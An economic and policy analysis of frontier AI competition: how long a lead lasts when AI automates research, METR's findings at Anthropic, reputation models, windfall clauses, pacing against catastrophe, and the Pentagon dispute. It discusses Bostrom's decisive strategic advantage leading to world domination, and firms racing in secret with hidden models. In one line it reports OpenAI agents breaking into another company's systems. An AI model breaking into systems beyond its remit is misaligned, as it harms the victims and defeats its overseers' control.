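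## Would a lead last once AI does most of the research?

Rivals have caught up within months partly because people did most of the research. A follower's researchers worked about as fast as the leader's and could learn from what the leader had already done. If AI takes over most of that work, the developer with the best model will also have the best researchers and can use them to build the next model sooner. The short leads since GPT-4 would then be a poor guide to how long a lead would last.

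### How a three-month lead could grow

Suppose a leader is three months ahead of a follower and both improve at the same steady pace. Suppose also that research doubles in speed at any developer whose models reach a certain level. The leader reaches that level on 1 January and the follower on 1 April. In those three months the leader makes six months' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower makes three, so the lead grows from three months' worth of progress to six. It stays at six after April, when both move at the doubled pace.

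The follower is still only three months behind in time, though. On 1 July it reaches the level the leader reached on 1 April. Whether this lag also changes depends on who speeds up and when. The table shows the position after one year.

| Who doubles its pace | Gap in capability, in months of progress at the old pace | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 months |
| Both, on 1 January | 3 | 1.5 months |
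| Each, on reaching the same level | 6 | 3 months |
| Only the leader | 15 | 7.5 months |

The leader and the follower might speed up on the same date if the follower could rent the leader's new model and use it for its own research. In that case, the acceleration halves the lag. The leader might speed up alone if it kept the model to itself and the follower couldn't afford enough computing power to run thousands of AI researchers of its own.

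The pace could also double more than once, since each new model would be better at research than the last. At ten times the old pace, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, roughly the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The idea that such a gap could be decisive comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. He argued that whether one project gains this advantage depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months will probably finish the transition before the next one starts. If it takes decades, several projects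 will probably make the transition at the same time.

On this argument, the leader only has to use its temporary advantage in capability to stop the follower from reaching the same level, so the time lag doesn't have to grow. This is a much stronger claim than a winner-take-all belief, because a company could earn most of the profits from transformative AI without dominating anyone.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) trace the more recent debate in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quoting William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without an agreement to slow down. AI could speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or helping to manufacture more of them. A single company could use AI to improve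 its software on chips it already has, but the other two need factories and suppliers, which would normally sell to its rivals too.

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%. His critic Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. The two agreed that this was not a huge difference, but it matters a good deal to the condition for cutting corners. If settlement came when such AI arrived, Kokotajlo's estimate would imply a yearly chance of settlement, h, of at least 28%, and Erdil's about 10%. In the earlier example, the break-even prize was $333 billion when h was 30% and $1 trillion when it was 10%.

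### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models.

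METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

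Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". They also suggest that Anthropic thinks rivals could still catch up by learning its methods.

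METR's estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 when it included models from other developers, and this is the more relevant figure for the question of leads. METR suggested that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. In the example where each developer speeds up on reaching the same level, a three-month lead would equal 4.2 months of progress at the old pace with an acceleration of 1.4, and 5.7 months with an acceleration of 1.9.

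### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for acceleration from automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects two years of model improvement, at the baseline pace, within one year. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

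In the first version of its prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The announcement is therefore a forecast, and Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. In its document on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded that this model had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain.

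The company may have crossed the threshold earlier. In its August report, it estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated that the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of 15 July were already past the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

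Anthropic had incentives both for and against reporting that it had met the threshold. A company about to sell shares might want investors to hear that its research is speeding up, but meeting the threshold also invites closer scrutiny of its safety work.

### Models that outsiders never see

The public record may hide a growing lead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought one could still argue, from released models alone, that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Adding Anthropic's internal models ruled out that argument and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

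The gap between internal and released models could soon widen. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported staff concerns about models that neither company had made public. Six days later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A developer that holds back a model for safety but keeps using it for research can lengthen its lead, because rivals cannot rent the model or train on its answers.

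Amodei also suggested a legal waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed giving the public access to the model for at least 90 days before such use. Under Patel's version, rivals could rent the model before its maker used it to build a successor, so they and the maker might speed up at nearly the same time.

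### Limits on computing power and experiments

Faster researchers do not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers must have become for the overall pace of progress to double. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. In her simple model, research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so labour has to increase by the square of that, four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, and she settled on about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve.

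This is evidence against an explosion, since a tenfold speed-up only doubles the rate at which methods improve. On the same square-root rule, doubling that rate again with no extra computing power would take about four times as much labour. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered a more extreme case in which coding is half of the work and nothing can replace the other half. Even instant coding could then at most double output. Others at METR disagree with his modelling. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, a far larger increase than METR's estimate of the change in overall progress.

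Cotra nevertheless thought the acceleration could compound very quickly, because better models would keep increasing the amount of labour. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The forecast depends most on this part of the assessment, but it is also the hardest part to check, because Anthropic redacted the details of METR's work on bottlenecks.

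A shortage of computing power slows the leader, but it also holds back followers with fewer chips, because they can copy the leader's methods but not its hardware. If experiments become the main limit on research, OpenAI and Google could probably stay close to Anthropic, while developers with a tenth of the computing power would fall further behind. That would make a small group of winners more likely than a single one.

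### Leaks, theft and rivals that speed up too

Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues argue that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Acceleration also makes theft more rewarding. In the case where each developer speeds up at the same capability level, a follower that stole the leader's model on 1 April would immediately gain what used to be six months of progress, twice as much as before. But AI systems that do research don't change employers, so one of the usual ways methods spread may matter less.

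Rivals could also automate most of their research independently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation, and that this was starting to happen "across the industry". He was arguing for an industry-wide slowdown, and that argument is stronger if every company is accelerating. But he also had a commercial reason to present Anthropic as uniquely far ahead, and he didn't. METR examined only one company from the inside, so its assessment can't settle whether the others are accelerating too.

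### Slow adoption

Even a large lead in capability earns little until customers use it. In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They expect rapid improvement to continue and take automated AI research seriously, but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that much of the disagreement about how urgent the danger is comes from a similar combination of views, in which AGI arrives soon but the physical world changes slowly.

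Suppose customers adopt a new kind of AI at a steady rate over three years. A leader with a three-month head start will have signed up one twelfth of them when the follower arrives, and must compete for the rest. But the leader can use the new model in its own research immediately. Its technical lead could therefore grow while slow adoption keeps its profits from that lead modest.

### How much could the winner keep?

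The prize, V, includes only what the developer gains. Customers, governments and charities might receive much of the value even if no rival caught up.

An ordinary tax on profits would do little to restore the incentive to be careful. The earlier developer believed in a $2 trillion prize and expected cutting corners to gain it $4 billion a year and cost it $2 billion. A 21% tax, the US federal rate, would shrink both the gain and the loss by 21%, so the developer would still gain twice as much as it lost. A special tax that took 60% of the prize and left ordinary profits alone would reduce the gain to $1.6 billion, less than the $2 billion loss, and the developer would do the test if it believed in advance that the government could collect the tax.

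American antitrust law would probably be a weaker limit. It generally lets a company keep a monopoly won with a better product but forbids excluding rivals by other means. Cases also take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge ordered remedies in September 2025 without making Google sell its Chrome browser. Antitrust action might do more before settlement, such as by stopping a leader from buying its closest rival.

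A government might take control of the leading AI company. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The US Constitution requires compensation for seized property, so the owners might keep part of the company's value, but they would lose the open-ended gains that make the prize so large. The closer a company came to a decisive strategic advantage, the more reason its government would have to step in. A developer that expects world-changing power therefore can't consistently assume the state will leave it alone, unless it expects to become too strong for the state to stop.

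### The windfall clause

Developers could also agree in advance to give away much of the prize. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed such a pledge in 2020, called the windfall clause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* added it to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, a leader's safety level is its lead divided by the share of the winner's gain that a loser misses out on.

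Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead, losers get none of the prize, and the winner pledges to donate half of it. If every firm values a donated dollar at 60 cents, winning is worth 0.8 of the prize (the half kept plus 60% of the half donated) and losing is worth 0.3. The loser misses out on 62.5% of what the winner gains, so the leader's safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.48. If the firms place no value on the donations, the pledge halves the winner's payoff and the loser still gets nothing, so the safety level stays at 0.3.

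A firm with a safety reputation could also lose the rent it earns from that reputation. In this report's condition, the pledge halves the developer's gain from winning rather than losing but does not change this rent, however much or little the developer values the charities. A prize of $1.5 trillion would fall to $750 billion, below the break-even figure in the usual example.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* found that if firms adopt a suitable clause before a leader emerges, it can often make the race completely safe in theory and leave every firm better off. The clause would take effect only if all competitors signed, so no firm would risk being the only one to give up its winnings. Firms in the model rarely wanted to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. Enforcing the clause after the race is harder, because the winner may be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings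 that would hold it to its promise. OpenAI's removal of its profit cap shows that a developer may withdraw from such a commitment long before the race ends.

### Signs that a lead is growing

An observer would need to track separately how far followers trail the leader in time and in capability, counting models used only internally. If the time lag held steady while the capability gap widened, followers would be speeding up as the leader had before them. If both grew over several generations of models, the leader would be getting a benefit from automated research that its rivals were not.

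Assessments like METR's, if done at OpenAI and Google, would show whether those companies sped up at about the same time as Anthropic. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access, and has asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers. It would also help to know whether progress keeps accelerating when computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, and whether developers with much less computing power still follow within months.

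Prices would show whether the leading company was keeping the gains from its technical lead. If the premium leaders charge for a new capability began to last years instead of months, the winner-take-all belief would have much better support than it has today.

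## Does lasting competition restore the incentive to protect a reputation?

Lasting competition restores part of the incentive to protect a reputation. A developer that expects to keep selling to the same customers after the AGI race is settled has more to lose by cutting corners on safety than one that expects its existing business to disappear. But competition also pushes prices down, and if they fall far enough, the developer has hardly any extra profit from its reputation left to protect.

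### If the old business survives settlement

In the winner-take-all case, a rent of R a year was worth R / (r + h), because it stopped at settlement. If it continues, it is worth R / r, as in the ordinary condition. The extra chance of winning the prize is worth the same as before, so the developer cuts corners only when

D × V × h / (r + h) > q × l × R / r.

This makes the break-even prize 1 + h/r times as large as in the winner-take-all case. With the usual rent of $10 billion, q × l at 0.2, D at 2 points, h at 30% and a discount rate of 10%, the break-even prize rises from $333 billion to about $1.33 trillion.

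Whether the rent survives the contest matters most when the contest looks close to being settled. In the winner-take-all case, raising h to 90% lowered the break-even prize to about $111 billion. If the rent survives, the break-even prize is still about $1.11 trillion, because customers can keep punishing the developer after the contest ends.

If a developer thinks its business has a 50% chance of surviving, the break-even prize (with h again at 30%) is about $833 billion, halfway between the two cases. The number of rivals it has today therefore affects its conduct only if it expects the market to last.

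Patience can again strengthen the incentive to protect a reputation. Lowering the discount rate from 10% to 5% raises the break-even prize from $1.33 trillion to $2.33 trillion. But a lower discount rate also raises the value of a prize made up of lasting profits. If the winner expected an extra $120 billion a year forever, the developer would do the test at a 10% discount rate and cut corners at 5%.

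Suppose instead that rivals catch up after two years, and that the winner earns $1 trillion in each year before they do. This prize is worth about $1.74 trillion at a 10% discount rate and $1.86 trillion at 5%. The developer cuts corners at the higher rate and does the test at the lower one. A more patient developer therefore has more reason to be careful when rivals can soon end the winner's advantage, as they probably could if competition lasted.

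### When falling margins shrink both sides

Commoditization makes rival products interchangeable, which shrinks the prize for winning because the winner cannot charge much for a product that others can match. It can shrink the reputational rent just as much.

Suppose the prize and the annual rent, R, both fall by 90%. The prize is then no more tempting than before, because both sides of the condition shrink together. But skipping a test may still save as much as it did. If R is now $1 billion and the discount rate is 10%, the reputation at stake is worth 0.2 × $1 billion / 0.1, or $2 billion. A saving of $3 billion would be enough to tempt the developer even without a prize, whether or not it held the winner-take-all belief. To deter it, the rent would have to be at least $1.5 billion a year.

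The rent from being trusted does not have to fall as fast as other profits. If customers trust only one developer, it can charge extra for that trust even when its rivals' models are equally capable. If they trust three developers equally, each can take customers from the others by charging a smaller premium. The rent therefore depends mainly on how hard the trusted developers compete with one another.

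### Customers need somewhere to go

The economist Bengt Holmström argued that a firm with no rivals can become so trusted that it no longer needs to try. Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, used this argument to explain why rivals matter.

Suppose customers are 99.9% sure that a firm is careful. Careful firms produce a bad result 1% of the time and careless ones 10% of the time. After one bad result, the customers are still 99% sure. They blame bad luck and keep paying almost the same price, so the firm can stop being careful. Customers can foresee this, so they had no good reason to expect constant care.

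A rival with a clean record restores a firm's incentive to protect its reputation. If customers are 99.9% sure of the rival and 99% sure of the firm that disappointed them, they leave as long as switching is free. In Hörner's model, some firms are always careless, while others choose in each period whether to make an effort. In the equilibria Hörner focuses on, customers leave after a single bad result, and every firm that can be careful always is. Careful firms still get bad results sometimes through bad luck, and then they lose their customers too.

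Rob and Sekiguchi (2001), in *Product Quality, Reputation and Turnover*, described a milder version with two firms. A firm whose quality is too low loses customers to the other and has to lower its price, but it stays in business.

In terms of the ordinary condition, rivals raise l, the share of the rent that a developer loses when customers find out. They do much less for q, the chance of being found out. In the basic version of Hörner's model, the premium that a long-established firm needs is

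cost of effort × interest rate / ((a − b) / a),

where a is the chance of a good result with effort and b is the chance without it. At an interest rate of 10%, with a at 99% and b at 90%, the premium is 1.1 times the cost of the effort. If b is 98%, it is about ten times the cost. Skipping a safety test may change an AI customer's daily results by even less than that, and customers might refuse to pay the premium that would then be necessary.

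Hörner concluded that competition by itself is unlikely to help when customers know little and when firms' control over quality is limited and costly. The basic result also fails if switching costs anything, because a customer who is 99% sure of one supplier won't pay to move to another that is only slightly more trustworthy.

### How price competition can remove the premium

Klein and Leffler's account depends on buyers distrusting any firm that charges less than the price needed to keep it honest. Kranton's *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (2003) shows why sensible buyers might accept the lower price.

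As an invented example, suppose careful service costs $50 per customer a year, careless service costs $40, and the discount rate is 10%. The price must be at least $51 to deter cheating, because a profit of $1 a year forever is worth the $10 a firm could save by cheating. Suppose one firm then offers $50.50 for one year only. Cheating would still save it $10 per customer and lose it $10 in future profits, so buyers have no new reason to distrust it. With 1,000 customers, the firm gives up $500 this year, which it recovers if the offer brings in about 48 new customers who stay.

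Every rival has the same reason to undercut, so they cannot all keep charging $51. If the price stayed below that level permanently, no firm would have enough to lose by cutting quality, and buyers would stop trusting any of them. Kranton proved that under these conditions no equilibrium exists in which firms keep quality high, unless they respond to each other's past prices.

Her result holds only if enough of the new customers stay after the discount ends and the firm's sales do not become more erratic. Erratic sales matter because a firm with unusually many customers this year gains more by cheating them. If either condition fails, the premium can persist.

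Fedele and Tedeschi (2014), in *Reputation and Competition in a Hidden Action Model*, reached the opposite conclusion from Kranton. In their model, new firms can enter freely, yet quality stays above the minimum and firms make profits. A firm that undercuts its rivals loses customers, because buyers expect it to cheat when its margin is thinner. Firms in this model make the same offer in every period, while Kranton's undercutting firm lowers its price only once. Which conclusion holds therefore depends on whether buyers see a price cut as a short promotion or as the firm's new price.

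Kranton acknowledged that the evidence is thin. She cited a 1990 study by N. L. Rose, which found that less profitable American airlines had worse safety records, especially among small carriers. That fits her argument, although other differences between airlines could explain part of the pattern. As contrary evidence, she cited a 1989 study by Domberger and Sherr, which found that competition among British lawyers lowered the price of routine services and left customers more satisfied. The two findings may not conflict, because buyers can probably judge a routine legal service better than an airline's maintenance.

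Producers often dealt with the problem by limiting competition. Medieval guilds punished members for bad work, but they also restricted entry and output, which kept prices up. American law leaves less room for this. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would make construction unsafe. Courts would probably also reject an agreement among American AI developers to protect their margins in the name of safety. Such an agreement would also have the usual harms of price-fixing, and Kranton did not claim otherwise.

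### Why the number of rivals has a mixed effect

In Kranton's model, a firm that cheats never makes another profit, so more rivals cannot make its punishment worse. In *Imperfect competition and commitment*, Bar-Isaac (2004) lets such a firm keep selling, although everyone then expects its product to be poor. More rivals then reduce what the firm earns with a good reputation, but also what it earns with a bad one and what it can gain by cheating.

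In one of the paper's examples, a firm keeps its quality high only if it has between 3 and 23 rivals. The formulas imply that a firm with one rival would still make about 95% of its usual profit after losing its reputation, so it has little to lose. With 23 rivals it would make only about 71%, but its usual profit would be about a thirtieth of what it was with one rival. With more rivals still, that profit is too small to be worth protecting.

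Even with the best number of rivals in the example, the future loss from cheating is only about 5% larger than the immediate gain. The example proves that a favourable middle range can exist, but it can't be used to estimate how many AI developers would be ideal.

The similarity of the products also has an uneven effect. In another of Bar-Isaac's examples, a firm with five rivals keeps its quality high when customers do not see the products as substitutes. As the products become more alike, the firm stops keeping its quality high, resumes over a certain range, and then stops for good. Greater similarity makes customers more willing to leave a disgraced firm, but it also lowers every firm's profits.

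Dana and Fong (2011), in *Product quality, reputation, and market structure*, also found that a few firms can sustain high quality in cases where neither a monopoly nor a fully competitive market can. In their model, the firms keep prices high without any formal agreement, and a firm that cheats on quality may both lose its reputation and set off a price war. Part of the incentive to be careful therefore comes from high prices that a competition authority might want to bring down.

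### Restraint through fear of disaster

Lasting rivals may also hold back because they fear a disaster that would ruin them all. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh use their two-firm model to examine when this fear is strong enough to make firms hold back.

At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capabilities, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant rate slower than full speed. The firms run no risk while both stay at or below the threshold, but once the more capable firm goes above it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits.

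A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Suppose, for illustration, that a year at full speed adds 16% to a firm's own profits and takes 8% from its rival's. If both race, each firm's profits grow by about 8% a year. If safety advances at half of full speed and both firms advance only as fast as safety does, each firm's profits grow by about 4% a year. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far above the threshold the firms go.

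| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | Racing only | Racing adds 4 points of growth, which outweighs the risk |
| 4% to 8% | Racing or pacing | Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down alone gives up 8 points of growth |
| Above 8% | Pacing only | The firm in front gains by slowing down even if its rival races |

In general, if α is the effect of a firm's own progress, β is the effect of its rival's progress, and S is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, the lower limit is (1 − S) × (α − β) and the upper limit is (1 − S) × α. Faster safety progress lowers both limits. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the limits in the example would be 2% and 4%.

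In the middle range, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh also show that the firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks the arrangement. This is ordinary repeated-game reasoning, except that the punishment comes from the rival.

Under pacing in this model, a leader that is ahead of both the threshold and its rival may have to pause until the rival catches up. The two then advance together at the rate that safety progresses. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety takes so long that both firms prefer to keep racing.

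Patience makes pacing easier only if the danger grows as capabilities move further above the threshold, because a patient firm gives more weight to the larger risks that come later in a race. If the risk is constant, as in the example, the discount rate doesn't affect the limits.

The model has no customers who react to carelessness, and a disaster matters to the firms only because it ends their profits. Fear of disaster can therefore restrain firms that have no reputational rent. Halving every profit in the model would not change the limits, but halving the reputational rent halves what customers can take away. So commoditization might destroy the value of a reputation without weakening this kind of restraint. But the restraint depends on how dangerous the firms believe their work is. In the example, two firms that put the risk at 2% a year will race, no matter how long they expect to compete.

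### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

A threat to race works only if each firm can tell when the other has stopped pacing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm can race in secret during this delay and keep its lead once the rival responds.

With the growth rates in the example and a yearly risk of 5%, their formula implies that pacing can survive a delay of up to about four and a half years. Suppose instead that the firms compete more fiercely, so that a year at full speed adds 50% to a firm's own profits and takes 42% from its rival's. If both race, their profits still grow by 8% a year, but pacing survives a delay of only about nine months because a secret head start takes much more business from the rival. If the risk is high enough, pacing can survive any delay, since a firm doesn't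 want to race even in secret.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator with access to internal models, such as METR, could effectively shorten the delay. They assume that a model creates neither profit nor danger until its maker deploys it. But a developer that uses an unreleased model for its own research may gain from it immediately, which would make secrecy more tempting than in their analysis.

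### Where a reputation works best

Customers can do the most to keep developers careful when a few lasting firms sell distinct products at healthy margins and buyers can leave. The invented figures below all use a 50% chance of discovery and a 10% discount rate.

| Market | Yearly rent (R) | Share lost on discovery (l) | Expected loss from cutting corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm without rivals | $20 billion | 2% | $2 billion |
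| A few firms with distinct products | $10 billion | 40% | $20 billion |
| Many firms with interchangeable products | $0.5 billion | 80% | $2 billion |

The firm without rivals would skip the test to save $3 billion, because its customers have no other supplier. The firms with interchangeable products would also skip it, because they have almost no rent to lose. Only the firms in the middle row would do the test.

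Cheating may also be more likely to be discovered when firms are fewer and larger. Fedele and Tedeschi assume that news of cheating spreads faster when the firm is large, noting that more analysts follow big companies. In their model, firms with larger market shares can therefore credibly promise higher quality. Adding developers may also make the race more dangerous, as it does in most of the models discussed earlier.

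Today's AI market has some features of the middle row, since a few leading developers charge a premium for their newest models and some customers buy from several of them. But even in that row, a reputation can deter a developer only up to a point. A developer that believed in a $2 trillion prize would still cut corners with D at 2 points, h at 30% and rents that survive settlement.

Developers may also undermine these favourable conditions by making it harder for customers to leave. Xu and colleagues model a developer that decides how much technical information to publish about adapting its AI model. Publishing more helps customers build products, but they can reuse some of that knowledge to adapt a rival's model. When experience with the developer's model gives customers a moderate reason to stay, the developer does best to keep its price high and withhold some of the information.

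Customers who rarely leave are also the most worth winning with a discount, so the price-cutting Kranton describes is most likely to be profitable for them. Lock-in can therefore reduce the rent while firms are competing for customers, and later reduce the share of the rent that those customers can take away by leaving.

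## Does a safety reputation help a developer win?

A reputation for safety might help a developer build AGI first, though the calculation so far has treated the two as competing goals. Researchers may prefer to work for a careful company, customers and investors may give it more money for computing power, and governments may trust it with work they would refuse to others. If so, cutting corners on safety would also put at risk the developer's chance of building AGI first.

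How much this matters depends on how far a developer would fall behind if outsiders found out. Two events in 2026 are rough tests of this. Anthropic lost government work by refusing the Pentagon's terms but gained many consumers. OpenAI kept gaining business customers after its agents broke into another company's systems.

### Adding the good name to the calculation

Let e now stand for the amount by which exposure lowers a developer's chance of winning. Outsiders find out with probability q, so the net gain from cutting corners is D − q × e, and the developer cuts corners when

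(D − q × e) × h × V > q × l × R.

The table uses the familiar rent of $10 billion a year, with l at 40%, D at 2 points and h at 30%.

| Chance of winning lost on exposure (e) | Break-even prize, q = 50% | Break-even prize, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | $333 billion | $67 billion |
| 2 points | $667 billion | $74 billion |
| 3 points | $1.33 trillion | $78 billion |
| 4 points | No prize is large enough | $83 billion |

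With a 50% chance of discovery, a loss of 3 points leaves a net gain of half a point, so the break-even prize is four times as large as before. If the loss is 4 points, the net gain is zero and no prize justifies cutting corners. A large enough e therefore removes the incentive to cut corners, while a larger rent could only raise the break-even prize.

With a 10% chance of discovery, e would have to reach 20 points to do the same. Delayed discovery also weakens the effect, since the contest may be over before outsiders find out. If they find out only after a year, with q at 50% and a discount rate of 10%, even a loss of 4 points leaves a break-even prize of about $583 billion.

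### Recruits and the "race to the top"

The best-known case for a large e comes from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top", in which one company's responsible practices push others to adopt them. He says that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down what it was. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

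Amodei published this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and he has an interest in believing that his company's strategy works. Candidates also have a reason to tell a new employer that they admire its principles. No independent survey seems to have measured how much safety matters to AI researchers compared with pay, colleagues or access to computing power.

The other evidence about staff is indirect. In the Pentagon case, 38 employees of major AI companies signed a court brief saying that the government's actions threatened to chill professional debate about AI. That suggests some sympathy for Anthropic among the people it might want to hire, but it doesn't show that any of them would change jobs. A good reputation also doesn't keep everyone, as Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic showed.

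If the race to the top works as Amodei describes, it also removes the advantage that drives it. Once every developer has adopted a safety practice, recruits who care about it no longer have a reason to prefer Anthropic. Developers could still have an incentive to keep the practice, though, because those recruits would see a developer that dropped it as worse than all its rivals.

Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy, since a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. This suggests that he too believes being careful can shrink a developer's lead, and that a good reputation doesn't always make up for the loss.

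### What business buyers and investors pay for

Buyers' reasons for choosing a developer are hard to separate. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, tracks which of its American customers pay for AI. According to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Now Wins 70% of First-Time Enterprise AI Buyers* (2026), Ramp credited Anthropic's success partly to "cultural positioning rather than pure performance metrics". Intelligibberish is a little-known site describing someone else's analysis, and "cultural positioning" could refer to popularity among programmers as easily as to safety. The article also suggests that some companies bought from Anthropic to depend less on OpenAI.

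In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, ranked computing power and energy as Anthropic's biggest hurdles, followed by maintaining customers' trust and the accuracy of its models. He called safety central to Anthropic's brand and thought rogue behaviour by AI agents could damage business customers' trust. But he told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slowed the company's releases or limited what it earned from its best models. In the terms used here, he thought both D and e might be above zero.

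Investors have been willing to fund Anthropic. It raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, and its latest funding round before the share sale valued it at $965 billion. Its revenue grew fast enough over the same months to explain the increase on its own. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it. With that much cash, a slightly better reputation among investors would probably do little to speed up its research.

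### The dispute with the Pentagon

Until 2026, Anthropic's restrictions did not keep it out of government work. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company got a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it reached an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million over two years. In talks over new terms that began that autumn, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

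On 27 February 2026, the day of President Trump's order to federal agencies, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government usually reserves this label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries (Fortune, 2026). Hegseth also told defence contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even outside their military work. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours, and more than ten agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, began removing Claude within days.

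Anthropic's executives described the damage in court filings in March, which The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (2026) summarised:

- The company expected to lose more than $150 million a year in recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts.
- A partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which ended expected sales of more than $100 million.
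- The dispute disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million.
- One customer paused a $15 million contract, and another cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million.

These items add up to about $450 million, less than 3% of the $17 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the third quarter. The total mixes annual revenue with deals that might never have closed, and Anthropic wanted to show the court that the harm was serious. Its executives also warned that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and insiders told Axios that a lasting ban could cost tens of billions over the coming years. A judge suspended the measures on 26 March, so those forecasts were never fully tested.

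More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the risks of being associated with it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reported that the design software company Figma, which built features for federal agencies on Claude, told investors that a ban might hurt its government sales.

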